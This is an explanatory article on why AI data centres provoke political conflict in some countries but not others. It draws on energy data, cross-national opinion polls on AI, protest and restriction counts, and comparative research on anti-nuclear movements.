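# Why AI infrastructure becomes politically contested in some countries and not others

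## What counts as a conflict over AI infrastructure?

A conflict over AI infrastructure is an open political dispute about the buildings, power supplies and land that artificial intelligence (AI) needs. These disputes are nearly always about data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store and process data. Data centres have carried email, websites and video for decades, but AI data centres are a newer kind used mainly to train AI models or run them for users. During the 2020s, they set off protests, legal halts to construction and election fights in some countries, but were built with little open dispute in others.

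### What a site takes and what it gives

AI data centres differ from older ones mainly in size. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) of power, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while a large AI centre can draw more than 100 MW, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The largest sites draw far more. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research institute Epoch AI based on satellite images and permits, puts the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. By November 2026 the site had about 1,037 MW for its computers, not counting cooling.

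A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site running at full load all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, about as much as Estonia. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the country's renewable plants generated 3.6 TWh in 2025 and covered 41% of its consumption, which puts the total near 8.8 TWh. The city of San Diego uses some 7 TWh a year, since it draws about 800 MW on average by Epoch AI's comparison. The site's consumption would equal nearly 2% of the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030. A site does not necessarily run at full load, and at an average load of 70% it would use about 6.1 TWh a year.

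Power lines and power stations must cover the highest demand at any one moment as well as the energy used over a year. About 140 proposed British schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Such totals tend to be too high, because some projects don't go ahead and, the IEA notes, developers often ask for a larger connection than they fill at first. If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, it has to recover the money from its other customers.

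Whether data centres raise household bills depends on the grid, so a complaint about bills may be well founded in one country and mistaken in another. Northern Virginia is the largest data centre market in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that data centres were paying their full share of current costs. It also estimated that new power plants and lines could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The IEA notes that where a system has electricity to spare, extra demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs more widely.

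Water use varies even more. JLARC found that most Virginian data centres use about as much as a large office building or less, but a few use far more. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* warns that grouped sites can need as much water as a small town. It also lists the land taken up by buildings, roads and transmission lines, and the fumes and noise of diesel backup generators. A third of the state's data centres are near housing, and cooling equipment hums at low frequency day and night. JLARC's auditors judged the hum rarely loud enough to break a noise ordinance, but some neighbours told them it affected their well-being.

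In return, a locality gets tax revenue and construction work, but few lasting jobs. A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre employs about 50 people full time, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction, which lasts 12 to 18 months. JLARC credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across Virginia, of which about 59,000 are temporary construction jobs, according to George Mason University (2026). In the five Virginian localities with relatively mature markets, data centres provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax on the industry's equipment in one year, and George Mason University estimates that the state recovers about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar forgone.

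### Who decides

Several parties have to agree before a site opens. The developer chooses the place and takes options on land. The utility and the grid operator decide when the site can connect and how much power it may draw. A planning authority, in the United States normally a city or county council, rules on zoning and permits. State or national governments write energy, tax and environmental law and can take the siting decision away from the council, which is called preemption. Where a ministry approves large projects from the start, councils have much less power to refuse them.

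The order of these steps matters as much as which ones occur. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026) describes how firms negotiate over land, power and tax breaks in confidence, often before residents hear of a project. A council that listens to objections before it grants permits is deciding whether to have the site at all. Once it has granted them, the dispute tends to be only about the terms.

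### Four levels of conflict

"Opposition to data centres" can mean private opinion, mobilization, formal restriction or national politicization. A country can have a lot of one and very little of another.

Private opinion is what people think, whether or not they act on it, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. The Next Web's *Data centre backlash goes national as protests hit 42 US states* cites a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 14% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre in their own community. Answering a survey takes little effort, and for many respondents the question is hypothetical. Only 42% of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned site, according to Pew Research Center figures in ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). In countries where people fear the authorities, respondents may give cautious answers instead of their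 real opinions.

Conflict can also be measured through social media, which is easier but has a different fault. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorts posts on the discussion site Reddit by their stance on data centres. Of roughly 240 hostile posts, 31 fell under political opposition. In another hostile post, a user asked why a Canadian province was courting a 400 MW data centre while warning residents of blackouts. Such posts are good evidence of the reasons people give, but not of how many people share them, because Reddit users choose whether to post and are not representative of the population.

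Mobilization means people acting together on a grievance. Researchers mostly measure it by counting protests. ACLED, an organisation that logs protests and political violence, recorded close to 75 American demonstrations against data centres between January and April 2026. On one Saturday that July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states (Reuters, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026), coordinated by a group named HumansFirst. That is nearly twice the earlier four-month total, but some of the increase must reflect the arrival of a national organiser rather than a sudden change in how many people objected. Protest counts also leave out people who fill a planning hearing, sign a petition or go to court.

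International comparisons are harder still. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* (2025), for example, draws on English-language news and includes only protests against a national government or its policies. It generally counts only those that reach 10,000 people, or 1,000 in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free". It also warns that local authorities often understate crowds and that organisers may inflate them. The tracker suits its own purpose, but it would miss almost all disputes over data centres. Farmers who block a road over a water permit rarely number 10,000, and the newspaper that covers them may not publish in English.

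Censorship makes the problem worse, since a zero in a protest database can mean that nobody protested or that nobody could report it. Even where the press is free, the record depends on local news coverage. Miklian found that in American counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered 60% of projects by the month the projects first appeared in his records, compared with 40% in counties with fewer outlets.

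Formal restriction is a legal act, such as a moratorium (a temporary halt to approvals or construction), a zoning limit or a ban. It is the easiest of the four to count because it leaves a dated document, but published totals still differ widely. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware reported bans in "more than 69 jurisdictions", while Miklian counted 603 restrictions in 445 American counties up to October. The gap is partly due to timing, since 534 of the 603 date from 2026, and partly to definition, since Miklian counted much more than bans.

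A restriction is also weaker evidence of protest than it looks. Miklian found no data centre project on record in 256 of those 445 counties, so officials there were often preparing for developers who had not yet come. A moratorium also doesn't necessarily stop existing proposals. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for sites of 20 MW or more but let two projects already in the permit process continue under the old rules.

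Some analysts count disrupted projects instead. Data Center Watch counted 75 in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* notes that Data Center Watch is a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, not a campaign group. It is hard to tell what caused each disruption. Fortune (2026) describes a developer who dropped a 250 MW project and blamed delays from new zoning rules, after residents had protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. Any of these may have led the developer to drop the project. Miklian traced 24 cancelled projects in counties that had passed an early restriction, and ten of them were cancelled before the restriction passed.

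National politicization happens when parties and national leaders start fighting over a local or technical matter. Researchers look for it in party programmes, parliamentary bills and campaign speeches. Programmes lag behind events because parties write them only every few years. They may also omit an issue, either because the parties all agree on it or because each is too divided to take a position. In countries where only one party is allowed to govern, there are no rival programmes to compare.

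American data centres show that a dispute can be nationwide and bitter without setting one party against the other, which is a reason to keep this level separate from the others. By Data Center Watch's count, about 55% of the elected officials who had taken a public stand by July 2026 were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. In November, developers lost all 42 local ballot questions that Miklian found, in both Republican and Democratic places.

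### How researchers explain protest

Research on protest offers four kinds of explanation. *Grievance* theories attribute protest to the harm or injustice people feel, and predict the most conflict where bills rise or wells run low. They do not easily explain why protest is rare even though hardship is common.

According to theories of *resources*, people with grievances also need time, money, organisers and a place to meet. In American land-use disputes, for example, homeowners with time to attend hearings have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

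Theories of *political opportunity* focus on the state. Independent courts, councils with the power to refuse projects, and public disputes among officials or parties give outsiders a way to influence decisions, so the same grievance may produce a lawsuit in one country and nothing visible in another.

Theories of *framing* concern how campaigners and journalists present an issue, including what they suggest the problem is and who is to blame. For example, they can present the same building as a source of local revenue or as a subsidy to very rich companies.

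In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) classify disputes over AI. They gathered 87 candidate cases from academic studies, news reports and a public database of AI incidents, and kept the 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority. This excluded general online discussion and private opinion. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and sometimes regulators. They contested an AI system's outputs, its design, the setting in which it was used, the conduct of the institution behind it, or its infrastructure.

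Data centres count as infrastructure. In Peculiar, Missouri, for example, the company behind a data centre project required non-disclosure agreements that kept elected representatives from telling residents the details. Pi and colleagues class this as avoiding scrutiny, one of six ways institutions respond to disputes. The other five are denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting the routes for a challenge, defending the system as the right choice, and conceding a little while delaying the rest. Disputes led to relief for individuals, a change to the system or its withdrawal, wider policy reform, or almost nothing.

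Five factors repeatedly affected whether a challenge gained or lost momentum. Four resemble the families above: harm that people can trace to someone, a visible coalition, an authority able to enforce a ruling, and the framing of the problem. The fifth is what the institution thinks it would lose by giving way, including whether it has an alternative. For a data centre, the obvious alternative is another town. Threatening to build elsewhere normally gives a firm power over officials who want its investment, but as Miklian argues, the threat has little force against residents who would be glad to see the firm go.

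All 43 cases had already become public disputes when Pi and colleagues found them. The factors can therefore help explain why one challenge got further than another, but not why none began elsewhere. Explaining that would require cases where nothing visible happened, which are unlikely to appear in news reports, court papers or incident records.

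## Do countries that distrust AI also resist data centres?

Opinion surveys cover countries with and without protests over data centres, so they make it possible to compare the two. If general feeling about AI drove conflict over its infrastructure, the countries with the most worried publics should also have the most disputes. Worry and disputes are loosely related at best. Pollsters disagree about which publics are worried, and residents have fought particular sites in countries where few people feel mainly concerned about AI.

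### Feelings about AI in cross-national surveys

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 people in 24 countries between January and April, and with 5,023 Americans in June. The medians across the 25 countries were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%), and lowest in South Korea (16%). The excited outnumbered the concerned only in South Korea and Israel.

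Pew has since expanded its survey to 37 countries. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern has grown in some places and is especially widespread in high-income countries.

The polling company Gallup got a much more positive result in 2026, also from 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI. In 25 countries, most of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 most people expected it to be good for their country. The figures come from Gallup's World Poll, which normally interviews about 1,000 adults per country. Like Pew, Gallup found a lot of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). People in rich countries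 with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

A third company, Ipsos, surveyed 32 countries for its yearly AI Monitor in 2026. On average, about as many people said they were excited about products and services that use AI as said they were nervous about them. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that excitement was mainly in Asia and Latin America and nervousness mainly in Europe and North America. Another Ipsos report, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, shows that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited than people in the other countries. Of all 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

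Other polls support parts of this pattern. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that divide in a comparison of nine countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* discusses another nine-country poll, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, against 35% in continental Europe. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers 47 countries, puts trust in AI at 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. The income pattern is only a tendency, though. In Pew's survey, people in Japan, Germany and Israel, all rich countries, were less concerned than those in the median country, while Brazilians were far more concerned.

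### Why the surveys rank countries differently

In 23 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, more people were concerned than excited about AI, while in nearly all of the 37 Gallup surveyed, more people were positive than negative. Most of that difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Pew made people weigh one feeling against the other, while Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so people could say yes to several.

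Gallup chose that form after trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that interviewers first asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried, and participants objected to having to choose. One Indian woman put herself at 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also feared that AI would kill people.

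The form of a survey question can change whether hope or worry comes out ahead. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 20 feel only hope, 10 feel only worry and 70 feel both. Of those 70, 40 lean towards worry and 30 are evenly balanced. If they answer separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling, 90 report hope and 80 report worry. If the same people answer Pew's question, 50 are mainly concerned, 20 are mainly excited and 30 are in between.

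A middle option has a similar effect. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% the positive one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% expected more good. All five surveys still found more negative than positive answers, so for a public as worried as America's, the wording changes the size of the gap but not its direction. Wording can matter much more in countries where most people have mixed feelings. South Koreans were the least concerned in Pew's international survey, but 61% chose the middle answer and only 22% were mainly excited.

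Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it, whereas Pew's percentages include everyone. Fewer than half of Indians in Pew's survey had heard or read even a little about AI, and about a quarter did not answer the question about concern and excitement. This partly explains why only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. Excluding the non-answers raises the share to about 26%, which is still low.

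The way pollsters reach people also affects the results. Pew interviewed face to face in ten countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, and by phone in most of the others. Ipsos recruits mostly online, so in countries where much of the population is offline, its samples lean towards people who are urban, educated and better off. In Pew's survey, people who are online nearly all the time were more likely to be mainly excited about AI. Ipsos' method should therefore make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are, which may be why Latin America is among its excited regions while Brazil is among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey.

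Finally, the pollsters asked about different things. Ipsos asked about AI products, Pew about AI in daily life, and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs, about whether AI is good for humanity. The same person may enjoy an AI photo editor, dislike AI in daily life, and think it good for humanity in the long run.

### What lies beneath a national average

In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used that last question to study why people view AI favourably or unfavourably. They analysed 40,960 respondents in 24 countries and territories, including Bangladesh, Japan, Kenya, Peru, Sweden and the United States. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. Nearly 12% of respondents had not heard of AI. Of the 33,803 who gave a judgement, 57% thought it was good for humanity.

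A statistical model predicted each person's judgement of AI from their other answers. Given one person who viewed AI favourably and one who did not, it could tell which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better. In separate models for each country, repeated on ten random splits of the data, that belief was among the ten strongest predictors at least once in all 24 countries. Favourable views also went with openness to letting experts make decisions, more education, use of email, trust in other people and openness to immigration. Confidence in government had no such simple relationship with views of AI, and sometimes went with less favourable ones.

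When the model was trained on 23 countries and tested on the one left out, its average success rate fell to about 65%, and in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it did little better than chance. The reasons people like AI in one country are evidently a poor guide to the reasons in another.

Flanders and Nungsari therefore warn against judging a country's receptiveness to AI by its average. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The favourable share ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups, and differences between groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's judgements. Every group had large numbers on both sides. Religious traditionalists appeared among both the most and the least favourable groups, so a simple scale from traditional to modern values does not predict views of AI. The groups cut across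 borders, so the 0.7% does not measure how much countries differ, but it does undermine the idea of a national culture that is for or against AI.

Similar average opinions of AI can also have different causes. In a cluster of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, 66% of those who gave a judgement thought AI good for humanity. The figure was 61% in a cluster of ten mostly rich countries and territories, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States. In the richer cluster, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science than others in their country were about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favourably. There was no clear link in the other cluster. The 66% also excludes people who had never heard of AI, who were much more common in that cluster.

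None of these surveys asked about data centres. Faith in science predicts well whether someone thinks AI will help humanity, but there is no obvious reason it would make them accept more noise on their street or a higher electricity bill.

### Opinion about data centres themselves

The EU and the British government both plan to roughly triple data centre capacity, and in November 2026 YouGov asked people directly whether they supported this. It surveyed between 1,002 and 1,123 adults in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and Ireland, and 2,366 in the United Kingdom. The campaign coalition People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll, and Palstra (2026) reports the results on its behalf in *Homes first, data centres last*. In Ireland 68% were opposed, in the United Kingdom 64% and in France 55%. Opponents also outnumbered supporters in Spain, Italy and Poland, and opinion in Germany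 was evenly split.

Respondents also ranked homes, local industry and data centres by priority for connection to the electricity grid. Among those who gave a ranking, between 74% and 88% in each country put data centres last. Between 74% and 87% said local communities should get a vote on whether a data centre is built.

People vs Big Tech, a coalition of more than 170 civil society groups, many of which campaign against large technology companies, had an interest in a hostile result. However, YouGov is an established pollster, and the coalition published the German tie, which does not help its case. The choice of questions is a larger problem. Few people would put a data centre ahead of somebody's home, and more than four in five in every country agreed that decision-makers should protect families from higher electricity bills, which is hard to disagree with. The coalition provides the full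 tables only on request, and its summary does not show whether the question on tripling mentioned jobs or tax revenue, or whether it came after the questions about bills, which would have made people think about higher costs.

The question also named the EU in six countries but the national government in the United Kingdom, so some of the British opposition may be opposition to the government. For these reasons, the differences between the EU countries, where people answered the same question, are better evidence than the exact percentages.

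These results partly match concern about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of Britons, 35% of the French and 29% of Germans were mainly concerned about AI, and the three countries rank in the same order on opposition to tripling. Italy does not fit, because it had the highest concern of any European country in the survey, at 50%, but is not among the three where Palstra reports a clear majority against tripling. With so few countries and about a year and a half between the surveys, the match in the other three could easily be a coincidence.

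### Opinion and protest side by side

The table shows the shares of people who were mainly concerned or mainly excited about AI alongside disputes over data centres in the same countries. Only the United States has a count of protests, from ACLED and Reuters. The other entries are single disputes that journalists have documented. They show that people mobilized there, but they cannot be used to rank the countries.

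| Country | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | Mainly excited about AI, 2025 | Recorded opposition to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | Close to 75 demonstrations in January–April 2026; 142 protests on one day that July |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | Anacé Indigenous people protested against a site at Caucaia, in the north-east |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | Residents campaigned against a site on protected land at Potters Bar, north of London |
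| Netherlands | 34% | 16% | Residents campaigned against a Meta site at Zeewolde, and the company dropped it in 2022 |
| India | 19% | 16% | Farmers near Visakhapatnam resisted giving up land for a Google site |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | Residents of Goyang and Gimpo, near Seoul, campaigned against sites close to their homes |

The American and Brazilian rows fit the idea that worry about AI leads to protest, but the Indian and South Korean rows do not. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI of any public Pew surveyed, yet residents near Seoul still organised against particular data centres, largely over noise, power cables and electromagnetic fields. The farmers near Visakhapatnam were defending their land and would have objected in much the same way to buildings meant for video streaming.

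The opposite case, a country where people worry about AI but don't protest against data centres, is harder to establish. People in Greece and Australia were almost as concerned about AI as people in the United States, but a lack of reported protests there could mean that people were content with data centres, that local disputes went unreported, or that developers had proposed few large sites near homes. A fair comparison would need the number of proposed sites in each country as well as the number of protests.

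Tracking one country over time avoids some of these problems, because its language, press and political system stay largely the same. Pew found that 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later. Over roughly the same period local restrictions on data centres multiplied, and nearly nine in ten of those in Miklian's count date from 2026. Concern about AI had already grown a good deal after 2021, so a general dislike of AI may have been necessary for the conflict, but it cannot explain why the conflict took off when it did. Americans' views of data centres are separate from their views of AI, and they changed as data centres became an issue in election campaigns.

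### Why opinion predicts mobilization poorly

National polls measure the wrong population for a local dispute, so a national majority in favour of AI offers a developer little protection. Suppose that 80% of a country's people like AI and that a town of 20,000 has the same mix of views. If one in twenty of the 4,000 residents who do not like AI came to a planning hearing, those 200 people would fill most council chambers. Some of the 16,000 who like AI might also come to object if the site were next to their homes.

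Protests against AI and protests against data centres also have different targets. In February 2026 demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's offices in London, where there was no data centre. Many people who worry about AI taking jobs or escaping human control live far from any proposed data centre and have no planning application to object to. Someone living beside a proposed site may use a chatbot every day and still object to the substation. Gallup's finding that heavy AI use and fear of the future go together in the West suggests that using AI does not by itself make people comfortable with its consequences.

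Most surveys also don't measure how strongly people feel or whether they would act on it. When Ipsos offered Americans extreme answers, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good", as Roser notes. A question with only two or three possible answers would group that 17% with people who are mildly uneasy and much less likely to attend a council meeting.

People with strong feelings still need a proposal to object to, and a council, court or regulator that can refuse it. In Ireland, where opposition to tripling was strongest, much of the conflict has taken place in planning appeals and legal challenges instead of street protests.

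## Why did nuclear power divide some countries and not others?

Nuclear power is a better-documented case of the same puzzle. In the early 1970s, governments in most rich countries planned to build reactors, and opponents in nearly all of them made similar arguments. By 1988 France was getting 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, a little more than it had planned in 1974, while Denmark had given up its plans without building a nuclear power station. Most researchers who have compared these countries attribute the difference to politics but disagree about which part of politics mattered.

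### Access to decisions and the power to carry them out

In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi traces the term "political opportunity structure" to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of protest in American cities. Sidney Tarrow later divided it into four parts: how open the formal routes into politics are, how stable political alliances are, whether outsiders can find allies, and whether elites are in open conflict. Kriesi would restrict the term to things campaigners must take as given when planning a protest, such as a country's constitution but not a minister's reply to last week's march.

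Most later work on nuclear power builds on, or argues with, Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt asked how easily a new demand could get into politics in each country, which depends on how many parties there are, whether parliament can act independently of the government, and how ministries deal with interest groups. He also asked how well each state could carry out its decisions. States do this better where administration is centralised, the government has influence over industry and finance, and courts rarely overrule it. Each of the four countries has a different combination of openness to new demands and ability to carry out decisions.

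| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity to carry out policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Sweden: critics work through parties and official procedures, gain new rights to take part, and get substantial changes of policy | United States: critics work through official procedures and gain new rights to take part, but policy tends towards stalemate |
| Closed access | France: critics turn to confrontation, gain few rights to take part, and get only limited reforms on the elite's terms | West Germany: critics mix confrontation with official procedures and gain little directly, and policy tends towards stalemate |

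Opponents' access to political decisions affects their tactics, because people who can persuade a party to take up their cause, or speak at a licensing hearing, have less reason to occupy a building site. The state's capacity to carry out its decisions affects the results. A centralised state can build a reactor despite objections or, if its leaders change their minds, cancel a whole programme. A state that needs the cooperation of regional governments, courts and private utilities can do neither quickly, so opponents who fail to change its policy can still delay it.

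Kitschelt also expected closed access to put pressure on the political system, for example by driving critics to found new parties. West Germany's Greens, who grew largely out of the anti-nuclear movement, fit this well. Student movements in the late 1960s had already differed in tactics in the same way, with more militancy in West Germany and France than in Sweden or the United States. The student movements are only partly independent evidence, because anti-nuclear groups recruited some of the same people.

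A rival theory held that governments protected nuclear power where the national energy industry was too weak to manage without help, as in France, but not where the industry was strong, as in the United States. Kitschelt rejected this theory because West Germany and Sweden also had comparatively weak energy industries, yet both retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

A harder problem for the four-way scheme is defining success. People who oppose a power station want to stop it, so a stalemate may be enough. Kriesi therefore separates proactive success, in which a movement gets a new policy, from reactive success, in which it prevents something. Weak states seldom deliver new policies but give opponents many chances to block a project. Opponents of data centres also usually want reactive success.

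Kriesi also objects that Kitschelt's categories mix a country's formal institutions with the actual balance of power at the time. He classifies countries by their institutions and by how their authorities habitually treat challengers. West Germany's federal system and strong courts gave critics formal ways to block a project, but its authorities had a long tradition of excluding and repressing them, so opponents could expect vetoes but not concessions. The Netherlands had a centralised state with few formal openings, but its authorities habitually negotiated with critics, so opponents could expect concessions but not vetoes. France had closed institutions and excluded challengers, while Switzerland had open institutions and included them.

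### What happened after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive clouds drifted over all four of Kriesi's countries. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) treated the accident as a natural experiment. If fear or harm alone produced protest, it should have risen by similar amounts in each country.

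They counted anti-nuclear protests from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper per country: the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, *Le Monde*, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and *NRC Handelsblad*. They used the highest crowd estimate in each report, which was usually the organisers' own. This exaggerates the crowds, but should do so to a similar degree in each country. Checks against other records suggested that the newspapers covered nearly all the important protests.

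Protest rose sharply in West Germany, where opponents held mass demonstrations, set up blockades and sabotaged electricity pylons. It rose modestly in Switzerland, where a few large demonstrations accounted for most of the increase. In France the number of protests rose slightly but attendance hardly changed. In the Netherlands neither changed, and the few rallies drew a few dozen people each. Germans in Saarbrücken demonstrated against the French power station at Cattenom, but the French did not.

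West Germany already had an anti-nuclear campaign when the Chernobyl accident happened. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant being built at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, to reprocess used nuclear fuel. The movement had organisers, national attention and a building site to protest at. The Social Democrats (SPD) had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, and after Chernobyl their party congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Some state branches of the Free Democrats, a governing party, turned against Wackersdorf, and the Christian Democratic president, Richard von Weizsäcker, expressed doubts about nuclear energy. The federal and Bavarian governments pressed on, which gave opponents a reason to protest, while their political allies gave them some hope of winning.

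With national elections close, the Dutch government swiftly postponed a controversial decision on where to put two new reactors and ordered new studies of whether they were safe and necessary. This left the anti-nuclear movement, already weak after failing in 1981 to close the country's two existing plants, with nothing urgent to oppose. In October 1986 the Swiss government did much the same with its most controversial project, at Kaiseraugst, which kept protest there from growing further.

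In France, the Socialists backed the anti-nuclear movement while in opposition, but after winning office in 1981 they continued the nuclear programme almost unchanged. All the major parties then supported nuclear power, and many opponents gave up.

Officials also influenced whether people thought they were in danger after Chernobyl. Near the Rhine bridge at Kehl, German authorities kept children off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while French officials across the river declared very similar lettuces harmless. The West German federal government was as reassuring as the French one, but it could not make state and local governments agree, and several of them closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. French officials had no comparable disagreement.

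But the shock was not quite equal. According to OECD figures, average radiation doses over the first year were intermediate in West Germany and Switzerland and small in France and the Netherlands, which roughly matches the pattern of protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that nobody could assess the fallout reliably in the first weeks, and that it varied greatly within countries, reaching four hundred times the normal level in parts of France. Their best counterexample is the nuclear plant at Brokdorf, in northern Germany, which drew mass demonstrations although little fallout landed there. The doses also don't explain why Germans protested so much more than the Swiss.

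The comparison is weaker evidence about which political difference mattered most. West Germany had an active campaign, divided parties and a federal system at the same time, so comparing four countries after one accident cannot separate the effects of the three.

### Did opinion cause the cuts or follow them?

Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion and nuclear plant construction in eight countries. In the table, net opposition is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

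| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
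| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

Objective conditions explained little. Living near reactors doesn't account for hostility to nuclear power, since France and Belgium should then have had the most opponents in 1987, and they had few. Lack of domestic fuel didn't make Danes welcome nuclear power, although Denmark depended more on imported energy than any of the other seven countries. Public opinion in 1978 was also a poor guide to what governments built. The French were then slightly against nuclear power, while the Danes and Italians were on balance in favour.

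Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion mostly followed whether reactors were built. Where construction went ahead despite opposition, people came to regard reactors as a fact of life, and where governments stopped building, people took this as proof that something was wrong with the technology. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Opposition fell by only five and six points in France and Belgium, which could be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people each. Chernobyl also happened between the two surveys, so some of the increase elsewhere must be a reaction to the accident. It is still striking that opposition grew so much in Italy and Denmark and not at all in France.

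Protest did not simply follow opinion either. Over the 15 years, total attendance at anti-nuclear protests was 26,000 per million inhabitants in West Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. The Dutch were far more hostile to nuclear power than the French, but both protested less than the Germans and the Swiss. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that partial success keeps a movement going. French opponents lost so often that they stopped trying. Dutch opponents won the easier fight against new reactors, which left only the harder fight against reactors already running. Four countries are too few to establish the pattern, but Eisinger had found something similar in American cities, where protest was most common under governments that were neither very open nor very closed.

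### Eighteen countries instead of four

Much of this research covers France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States, partly because their anti-nuclear movements were large. Leaving out countries with small movements makes it hard to tell whether a movement's size matters. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb therefore compared 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, over the years before Chernobyl. For each country, Kolb estimated the share of intended reactors that the industry never built or had to shut down, excluding closures for purely technical or economic reasons. The share was 100% in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, 40% in the United States, 34% in West Germany, about 8% in Sweden, and zero in Belgium, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

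Kolb measured how open each country's institutions were by scoring six items from 0 to 2: the strength of parliament against the government, federalism, the strength of the second chamber, the availability of referendums, the courts' power to review laws, and the number of parties. Switzerland had the highest total, 10, followed by West Germany and the United States with 8 each. France scored 1 and the United Kingdom 0.

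Kolb then ranked the countries on each factor and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with their ranking by share of reactors lost. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Factor | All 18 countries | 14 countries that had already introduced nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict among politicians | 0.63 | 0.59 |
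| Public opposition to nuclear power | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Open institutions | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.51 |
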